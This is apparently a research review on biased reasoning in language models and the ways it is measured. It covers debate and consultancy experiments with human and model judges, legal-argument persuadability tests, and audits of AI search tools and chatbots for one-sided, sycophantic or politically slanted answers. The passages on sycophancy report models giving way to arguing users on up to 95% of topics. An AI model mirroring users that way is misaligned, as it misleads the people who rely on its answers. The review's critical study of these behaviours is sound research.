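Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system in which GPT-4o proposes hypotheses about a set of data, tests them by running code, and looks for results that surprise it. To measure surprise, the system asks the model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the results and asks another 30 times. If the model says "true" $k_1$ times before and $k_2$ times afterwards, the formulas for its average belief are

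$$b_{\text{before}}=\frac{1+k_1}{32},\qquad b_{\text{after}}=\frac{1+k_1+k_2}{62}$$

The second formula pools both rounds, which biases the result toward the old belief. Suppose the model answers "true" 30 times before the experiment and never afterwards. Its answers no longer support the hypothesis at all, but its calculated belief falls only from 97% to 50%. Anyone who used these figures to study confirmation bias would mistake an effect of the formula for bias in the model.

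The system counts a result as a surprise when the calculated belief reaches or crosses 50%. If a model answered "true" 24 times out of 30 beforehand, it must answer "true" no more than six times afterwards for the result to count. So in every surprise, after seeing the new evidence, the model rejected its earlier view at least as firmly as it had held it. The system found surprises in data from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. GPT-4o can evidently drop an expectation when it sees a contrary result. The number of surprises doesn't measure how often it does so when it should, because the system searches for surprises.

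More of the surprises went from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way. The system's hypotheses are predictions of what an experiment will find. If the model mostly proposes hypotheses it rates as likely to be true, most of the beliefs that could be overturned will be positive ones, so the imbalance may not show that the model gives up its beliefs readily.

Claude v1.3 learned more from good payouts, Qwen3-8B reacted more to patients getting worse, and the surprises for GPT-4o mostly contradicted its own predictions. The tasks and models differ too much to compare directly, but the results don't support the idea that models share a general preference for good news.

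### Which human causes have a counterpart in a model

A model and a person may make the same error for different reasons, and the remedies may differ too. Psychologists have attributed biased reasoning in people to group loyalty, protection of self-esteem, limited effort and selective memory.

**Group identity.** People have reasons to agree with their party that have nothing to do with evidence, such as keeping friends. A model belongs to no party and shows no sign of such motives, but it has learned from text which positions go with which groups. A name or a persona can bring those associations into its answers and distort its verdict, as when models rejected statements from "a person from China" that did not match the official Chinese position. Models may not even be good at portraying people's desire to belong. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model families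 on 600 questions about what moves people to act, and found them weak on "love & belonging" and inclined to make people too rational and idealistic.

On present evidence, self-esteem is the explanation of human bias with the weakest counterpart in models. The human good-news effect concerns people's own health and safety, and Kunda's hopeful student wants to think well of himself. The closest model result comes from the slot-machine experiment, where learning became lopsided only when the prompt said that "you" had chosen. But small networks trained on the same games also showed this pattern, and nobody would attribute self-esteem to them. Other experiments found no sign of self-protection. Telling GPT-4o that it had already made a decision did not make it dismiss objections, and search agents were no more likely to persist with a failing approach when the prompt described the approach as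 their own.

People put more effort into examining evidence they dislike than evidence they welcome. AI judges can also stop examining evidence early. Several stopped checking an agent's work once they found something that fitted an expert's note. Asking a model to do more work may not fix this, because extra reasoning has sometimes left a model's error in place or made it larger.

**Memory.** People recall more of the evidence that supports their views. A judge model's training works like a memory that the model cannot inspect. Training one small model on a thousand flattering documents about an invented man made it mark down strong arguments against him. This seems the closest parallel of the four, and the cause is easier to establish in a model than in a person because researchers can choose what the model is trained on.

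Models also have causes of error that people lack or have in a different form. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts biases into four families by presumed mechanism and attributes one family to training on human preferences. In tests of that family, three models chose the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Telling the models that order is irrelevant largely fixed this. Similar instructions made errors in probability and decision problems slightly worse, so a remedy for one family may not work for another.

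The family in the classification that is meant to cover the evaluation of evidence lists the 1979 experiment among its sources, but contains only questions about social stereotypes. The models were 83% to 91% accurate on these questions when the right answer was that nobody could tell. These results leave open how the models would treat two conflicting studies on a disputed question.

In the clinical experiment, deleting a model's earlier estimate from the input and asking again reduced the average error of all eight models. This is the most practical difference between models and people, because a doctor who made a poor estimate six hours ago cannot choose to forget it.

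## Human and model judges given the same arguments

When researchers repeat an old human experiment on a model, they compare answers given years apart. A mismatch may come from differences in the period, the sample or the wording rather than from how people and models judge. Giving both the same arguments at about the same time removes most of these differences. Researchers can then also check whether people and models make mistakes on the same questions, which they can't tell from each group's average.

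### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which is right. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can question the adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge that always followed the adviser would score 50%, however much it knew at the start.

AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped it would be harder to construct a convincing lie than to refute one. The baseline, consultancy, resembles asking one chatbot for advice with nobody to contradict it.

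Debate and consultancy both supply the judge with arguments, so neither tests whether the judge searches for evidence in a biased way. Debate mainly tests how the judge weighs the evidence, because the judge sees a case for each side. In consultancy the judge hears only one side, which tests whether the judge allows for the missing case.

### People with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, with answers established from scientific papers. They surveyed 650 people about their beliefs about the disease and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with GPT-4o as the adviser or advisers. The advisers had reference sources to cite. After quality checks,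 448 sessions remained in each format.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points. That figure is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap is large for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

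For sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between the formats was not significant (p = 0.2). One caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the same comparison, but with about 220 sessions in each format, 4.7 points is about one standard error. A test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways in both formats. Mainstream judges seem to have been easier than sceptics for a single adviser to mislead. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

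Judges gave up their first answer in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser opposed it, according to Rahman and colleagues' counts. They write that an adviser's disagreement often triggered resistance, but people who were protecting their beliefs would have changed their answers less often. In consultancy, the bigger danger seems to have been trusting the adviser too much.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges' probabilities were worse than that baseline after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

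The study has a weakness as a test of confirmation bias, because the judges' strong beliefs often had little bearing on the claims they judged. Sceptics started only two to four points below mainstream judges in accuracy, so their general views had little effect on their answers. For example, one claim in the paper is that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, which a person could believe whether or not they trusted public health advice.

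### Models judging the same claims

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the claims, with and without personas built from the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 70.7% of the time, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%. With personas, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt to it.

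This result is odd because personas have made models more partisan or worse at reasoning in other experiments. Each persona combined several traits, so it is unclear which ones helped. The comparison also uses final scores, which reflect a model's prior knowledge of COVID-19 as well as the effect of the debate.

People and model judges were similarly accurate but often made different mistakes. The researchers reran each session's claim with a model judge and found that GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the person 67.9% of the time after debate. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree about 58% of the time, so the overlap beyond chance was modest. When the model was given a persona with the person's own traits and beliefs, agreement after debate was slightly lower, at 66.1%, although the persona should have made the model a closer stand-in. A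 developer could not have used these personas to predict which debates would mislead a particular kind of person.

### Do people learn more from debate than models?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 507 people and eight model judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Experts did not check the statements.

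Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers classified this general belief as right or wrong and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. The person then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it merely funded research into them and gave up. The person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

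In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. With only 92 people, the final accuracy in the debate condition is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. But people in two other conditions read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than in the main debate condition alone, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

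"Weaker" in the paper's title means that the judges score below the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on general benchmarks, not that they are weaker than people. When the researchers assigned them no beliefs, the models were right about 80% of the time on average before debate. In other runs, the researchers instructed each model to hold a right or wrong general belief, to imitate the two groups of people. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for the people in the main condition and four of the models. Some figures are calculated from the published averages.

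| Judge | No assigned belief | Right general belief | Wrong general belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

These results are more mixed than the title suggests. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined by an amount just short of significance. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points on average and GPT-4o gained 7. Both gains were significant and close to the human gain across the three groups. The small open models did worst. Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72% to 48% with no assigned belief.

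Much of the difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4 comes from their accuracy before the debate. Across the three human groups, debate corrected about 35% of people's wrong answers and overturned about 16% of their right ones. For Claude without an assigned belief, the figures were 18% and 10%. Claude was less likely than people to abandon a right answer, but it started with far more of them. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the human rates would have ended at about 77%, slightly below Claude.

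This calculation is only an illustration, because a judge that knows more would probably also change its right answers less often. Still, it shows that a rise from 41% and a fall from 85% do not establish that people handle debate better. The more relevant comparison is the share of mistakes corrected. Claude corrected a smaller share than people did, but it made only 28 mistakes. Each question appeared twice with the debaters' order swapped, so those mistakes may come from as few as 14 questions.

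### Discussion among judges

The researchers also tested whether discussion helped. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting worked better than discussion. When the researchers grouped individual answers in threes and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

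Panels of three or seven models with assigned beliefs discussed the debates for three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Requiring a consensus raised the minority's rate to 54% and lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. These panels also mixed demographic personas, so the improvement could have come from either the models or the personas.

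Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of identical models, judges with a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges with a wrong one. They suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive in these panels, but the difference was not significant in three-judge panels after they accounted for confidence (p = 0.22). The evidence that judges follow the majority is much stronger.

### Assigned beliefs and beliefs people hold

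After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief, whether that belief was right or wrong, while people with a wrong general belief moved towards the truth. The model's shift resembles the polarisation that Lord and colleagues reported in students in 1979 more than the people's shift does. But an assigned belief differs from one a person holds, and that difference could produce the same pattern.

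The assigned perspective is an instruction that stays in the model's input while it reads the debate. The researchers told each model to answer authentically from that perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have judged the arguments badly, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

An assigned belief can also contradict what the model has learned. A person who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed probably has no memory of Concorde contradicting that belief. Claude Sonnet 4, however, had learned most of the answers, since it was right 85% of the time without an assigned belief. With a wrong assigned belief it was right 13% of the time, so in most cases it was presumably disregarding what it had learned in order to answer as if it held the belief.

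The models also applied their assigned beliefs more consistently than people applied the beliefs they already had. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The topics were unfamiliar, and people's average confidence in their first answer was about 58 out of 100, so their views should be easier to change than a standing instruction.

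One advantage of assigning beliefs is that researchers can give the same model either one. People who hold a wrong belief may also differ from those who hold the right one in education or interest, which could affect how much they learn from a debate. To study something closer to a held belief, researchers could use questions that a model gets wrong without any prompting, or train it on documents that support one side, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their invented doctor.

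The human evidence also doesn't show how people respond to a debate on a question such as the death penalty, where a strong belief bears directly on the answer. The judges of COVID-19 claims held strong beliefs, but these barely affected their first answers. Beliefs affected first answers a great deal among the judges of scientific topics, but those beliefs were weak.

### The debater's belief and the judge's

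The debaters are also models, so they bring their own beliefs to a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

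All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. The researchers say this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, they measured only the debaters' beliefs beforehand, and the judge's own view could also explain the result.

When a dilemma pits keeping a promise against obeying the law, the debaters consistently put the law first. If Haiku did too, it might choose the side of the law however well each model argued, and debaters would then win more often when they argued for what they believed. On average, 84.5% of Haiku's 24 verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whoever was debating, which fits this explanation. One side may also have been easier to defend. To separate these causes, researchers would need questions on which the debater and the judge disagree, with the debater arguing each side in turn.

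A different test produced nearly the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model, one for that model's own view and one against it, without being told which was which. It usually rated the argument against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence when arguing against their own view.

The two results are compatible because the judges and tasks differed. Haiku chose an answer after a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat rated single arguments on set criteria. But neither result shows how the debater's sincerity affects a judge, because the judge's own beliefs could have influenced both results.

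If debaters argue better for what they believe, debate will lead judges towards the debaters' view. On a question about supersonic aircraft, a strong model's view is probably correct, so the judge becomes more accurate. On an open question, the judge could adopt the debaters' leanings and mistake them for the stronger case.

### Legal arguments and two law graduates

Judges in court have to be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested 20 model set-ups for this balance. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for both parties, and each judge model then ruled between opposing arguments by two different models.

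For any two advocates, the researchers measured how far a judge's rulings depended on who was arguing:

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. Because each advocate appeared on both sides at random, a judge that ignored the arguments should score about 0, while one that always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5. Each judge's highest score for any pair of advocates was between 0.13 and 0.41, so the stronger advocate in that pair won between 63% and 91% of the time.

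A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since better arguments ought to win more often, and a judge can score low without being firm. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least affected by the choice of advocate, but its rulings between two advocates were closer to guessing. It changed 58% of its rulings when the researchers swapped the order of the parties. When it first decided a case without arguments and then saw an argument for the other side only, it switched in 82% of trials. Even the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11% of its rulings when the order changed.

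Suttle and Lillis tested whether the models responded to what human lawyers would find convincing by giving two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party in the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The table shows how often they chose each advocate's argument.

| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
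|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1 most often, and it was also the most successful advocate with the model judges. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive to the model judges, but neither graduate ranked it last.

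Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to some features the graduates did not consider important. They may be right, but the graduates and the models had different tasks. The graduates compared two arguments for the same party, so their view of who should win could not directly favour either argument. The models had to choose between parties, so a preference for one outcome could affect the ruling. The two graduates also agreed little more than chance would predict, so there is no settled human ranking for the models to match. A fairer test would have a larger group of lawyers rule between the parties using the same pairs of opposing arguments the models saw, with the order reversed for half of them.

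## Audits of deployed search and answer systems

Without a log of the search, outside auditors of a commercial AI search tool have only its answer to work from. They can measure whether the answer covers only one side, but establishing why is much harder.

### How an audit turns an answer into numbers

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audits answers collected from the tools' public websites. A language model splits each answer into statements and marks which ones address the question. For debate questions, the model also labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position the question implies. Finally, it reads the text of every listed source and judges which statements each source supports.

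In the researchers' illustration, six of an answer's seven statements address the question. Of those six, three are for the implied position and two are against it. None of the five sources supports the third statement, so one in six relevant statements is unsupported. Only four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that backs the statement citing it, so its citation accuracy is 4/7.

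The measure of one-sidedness is

$$\text{one-sided}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer has both pro and con statements}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model also scores the answer's wording from 1 (strongly not confident) to 5 (strongly confident). An answer is overconfident only if it is both one-sided and worded with the greatest confidence:

$$\text{overconfident}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if one-sided}=1 \text{ and confidence}=5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

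Under these definitions, one opposing statement is enough to keep an answer from counting as one-sided, whether the answer has seven statements or 140. Longer answers can therefore pass more easily. If every statement had a 2% chance of opposing the question, an answer with 24 statements would have a 38% chance of passing, and one with 142 would have a 94% chance. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements counts as one-sided, because it has neither a pro nor a con.

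### Results from 2024 and 2025

The method began with an earlier audit by Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), *Search Engines in an AI Era*. They watched 21 specialists use the answer engines You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity. They also turned statements from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides of public controversies, into debate questions such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?"

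The researchers then asked the engines 303 questions from these sessions, of which 168 were debate questions and the rest were technical. The engines gave one-sided answers to roughly 50% to 80% of the debate questions. Perplexity had the highest rate even though it wrote the longest answers, so longer answers are not necessarily more balanced.

In August 2025, DeepTRACE put the same 303 questions to newer tools, including deep research tools, which run many searches and write a long report.

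| Deep research tool | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 | 90.2% |

Copilot gave one-sided answers more often than the other systems audited, but its answers were never overconfident. A cautious tone therefore doesn't show that an answer covers both sides.

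Some of the highest one-sidedness figures may reflect answers with little content rather than answers that argued for a side. Only about 13% of Copilot's statements and 12% of Gemini's addressed the question, or about five and three relevant statements per answer, compared with about 124 for GPT-5's deep research tool. An answer with three relevant statements can easily lack a pro or a con, and the published percentages do not distinguish such an answer from a long argument for one side.

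The model that did the labelling is another source of doubt. Its reported confidence scores correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators, and its reported judgments of whether a source supported a statement correlated at 0.62 with human judgments. However, these checks may apply to an older judge. The DeepTRACE appendix names GPT-4 as the model compared with people, but the method section names GPT-5 as the judge, and the 2024 audit reports the same 0.62 from a check of the same size. The researchers report no human check of the pro and con labels, on which every one-sidedness figure depends.

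### When the answer follows the question

Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research tool "why should we ban bottled water?" and, separately, "why should we not ban bottled water?" Each answer mostly supported the side in its question. The answer against a ban cited a university where plastic waste rose after a ban because students bought other bottled drinks, and the about 21 million Americans who depended on water systems that broke health standards in 2015.

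The researchers call these one-sided answers sycophantic. But a question that begins "why should we" calls for reasons on one side, which is what a student preparing a debate speech would want. A one-sided answer is a fault when the user wants to know whether a ban is a good idea and the tool leaves out the case against the position in the question. An AI judge that sends its own questions to such a tool also risks missing the opposing case.

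A one-sidedness rate doesn't show whether a tool agrees with the user or has a fixed position. A tool that always agreed with the user and one that always argued for the political left could both score 100%. As with search logs, an auditor can tell them apart by asking each question in a supportive, an opposing and a neutral form. If the answers take the same side in all three forms, the cause may be the model's leaning, its search results or the evidence itself.

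*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) applied this three-way design to 13 models, using 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. In each five-turn conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. When the user asked for the model's opinion, the median model sided with both the supporter and the opponent on 50% of topics. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, this rose to 79%.

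These figures are much higher than the small effects Adas and colleagues found when a user stated a view once. Five turns of growing pressure probably explain much of the difference. The behaviour also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the arguing user on 8% of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 95%.

The wording of a question also affects accuracy on plain facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 questions about news the BBC had reported the same day. The best systems answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice versions correctly. But according to Stanford HAI's summary of the audit, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, performance dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. A loaded question about a dispute often contains such a premise.

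### When equal space would mislead

Covering both sides is not always the right standard. Suppose that eight of ten independent trials of a remedy, all of similar quality, found no benefit and two found some. Suppose also that each trial was three times as likely to get the right result as the wrong one. A reader who starts out thinking the remedy has a 50% chance of working, and who counts all ten trials, should end with odds of about 1 to 729 that it works, or roughly 0.1%.

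Suppose an AI search tool describes two trials that found a benefit and two that found none, in two paragraphs of equal length, but omits six more trials that found none. Every sentence is accurate and every citation is correct, but a reader who knows nothing else about the subject will still put the chance of a benefit at 50%. This false balance comes from the choice of which trials to report.

The DeepTRACE measure would pass this misleading answer because it includes statements for and against. It would also pass a better answer that described the eight negative trials and then the two positive ones. But it would mark an answer as one-sided if it reported only that the trials taken together show no benefit, even though that statement is accurate and the most useful one in the example.

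Auditors can reduce the problem by sorting the questions first. Nogueira and colleagues put six topics with lopsided scientific evidence in a separate group: vaccine safety, the shape of the Earth, human-caused climate change, evolution, homeopathy, and ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19. On these topics, a model that takes the same side with every user may be right. Most of the larger models did so when asked directly, though several gave way on vaccines, climate change or evolution when the user kept arguing.

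ProCon's questions are mostly live controversies, so few of the one-sided answers in DeepTRACE are likely to be as easy to justify as a one-sided answer about whether the Earth is flat. But the evidence on an open question can still lean one way, as it leans against deterrence, and a fair answer would then give that side more space. An auditor would need an independent review of the evidence to judge whether an answer divided its space fairly, and DeepTRACE does not check whether answers are correct.

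### Search results, instructions and the model's own leaning

Turning off search is one way to separate its effects from the model's. Convovo, a design and research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, did this in a test of voting advice before the 2026 US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

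The models also searched differently. GPT more often looked up health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT sometimes searched for only the Democrat. Grok was more likely to search for both candidates, but this did not prevent a lopsided result.

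Parikh then reran 30 races without web search, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined in five, so its preference did not depend on what it found online. Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Its preference for Republicans appeared only when it could search.

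That points to Grok's queries and sources, as Parikh suggests, but the operator may also have influenced the search before it began. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of hidden text that the researchers could neither read nor remove, and that text could have included instructions about which sources to trust.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under several sets of past instructions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By July 2025, xAI's changes to the instructions had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. One instruction was not to trust mainstream media blindly. A version sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave more neutral answers, so an auditor who tests one version of a product may learn little about another.

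The Convovo test also used the models in an unusual way. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to recommend a candidate, and OpenAI objected that the forced choice does not reflect what its users see. A vote depends on the voter's values as well as the facts, and the prompt did not specify any values. The test shows that the two models chose very differently when forced to choose without them, but it does not establish that either misread the evidence about a candidate.

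Poor search can cause errors even without any political leaning. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Web search helped only moderately, and a curated database helped much more. The database helped partly because it made the task easier, since it came from PolitiFact's own articles, which explain the verdicts the models had to predict. But the result suggests that deployed fact-checkers often reach wrong verdicts because of the documents they find.

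### Who grades the answers

Developers also test their own products for political bias, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their own models as graders. In late 2025, Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compared the answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. OpenAI published a test that varied the political slant of its questions and used GPT-5 as the grader.

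Paired requests are a good way to detect unequal help, such as a polished essay for one side and a half-hearted paragraph for the other. They reveal less about how a model weighs evidence, because a model could write two equally persuasive essays on request and still favour one side when asked which is right. Equal scores would also be the wrong goal for a pair of requests about whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence shows that they do not.

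Outside auditors have similar difficulties. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, complained that developers are "grading their own homework", as reported in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. But Forum AI also graded the answers with its own model, which it built with advice from outside experts. It found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The figure does not show how many answers were biased, because it combines all three faults.

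Audits can also disagree about the same product. Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reported in *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* that 40% of Grok's answers leaned left and 33% leaned right in a June 2026 Washington Post test. Differences in the questions, the version of Grok or the definition of a leaning answer could explain the disagreement.

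Nogueira and colleagues measured how much the grader affected the results by having four models judge the same 300 conversations. Each model decided whether the assistant had ended by agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. All four gave the same verdict in 70.3% of cases, and at least three did in 91.3%. Agreement between any two judges ranged from 77.7% to 90.0%.

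The lowest figures all involved Grok 4.2, which labelled 21% of the conversations neutral, while the other three judges labelled 10% to 13% neutral. The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous conversations rather than to systematic bias in any judge. But a judge that labels ambiguous conversations neutral more often than other judges do will consistently make the systems it grades look more balanced. In an audit that reported only the share of neutral answers, replacing another judge with Grok could have raised that share by about 8 to 11 percentage points for the same conversations.

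Rewording the instructions mattered less. When the researchers asked the same judge, Qwen3.5, to give its evidence before its verdict, 92% of its verdicts stayed the same. But when they ran 148 of the conversations twice with identical settings, only 79% received the same verdict both times. An audit that asks each question once may therefore mistake chance variation for a difference between products.

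Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four judges trained on similar text could share a leaning and agree on the wrong label. Auditors could test for this by using matched pairs of answers and having people with different politics label a sample.

### Fact-checks on social media

On the social network X, users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and a similar bot run by Perplexity. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

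Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, but this difference does not show how often the bots were wrong. Suppose a bot rates 40 of 100 Republican posts and 25 of 100 Democratic posts false. If careful human reviewers find exactly the same posts false, the bot has made no mistakes. If they find 30 false posts in each group, the bot has rated at least ten accurate Republican posts false and missed at least five false Democratic ones. Renault and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have found the same partisan difference, which makes bias in the bots a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

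Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one bot rated the post true and the other false. The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Even if half of those posts came from each party, chance could explain a difference of up to about 14 points between the parties in Grok's agreement rate.

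Error rates by political side are available from a test by Just Facts, a research organisation, which asked four chatbots 100 questions designed to lead them into false claims associated with the left or the right. The results below come from a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*.

| Chatbot | Correct on false claims from the right | Correct on false claims from the left |
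|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accepted more false claims from the left, and Grok accepted more from the right. The gap for ChatGPT was statistically significant. The comparison is valid only if the two sets of claims were equally hard, but one set may have contained subtler errors or claims that experts still dispute. The comparison also used questions written to mislead, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

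*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied more recent requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. Among 19,042 posts that received a verdict of true or false, Grok rated 51.4% true. A Perplexity model that checked a sample agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. Grok evidently did not just agree with or reject every post. However, these figures do not show whether Grok treated the parties differently, and agreement between two AI systems does not prove that either is right.

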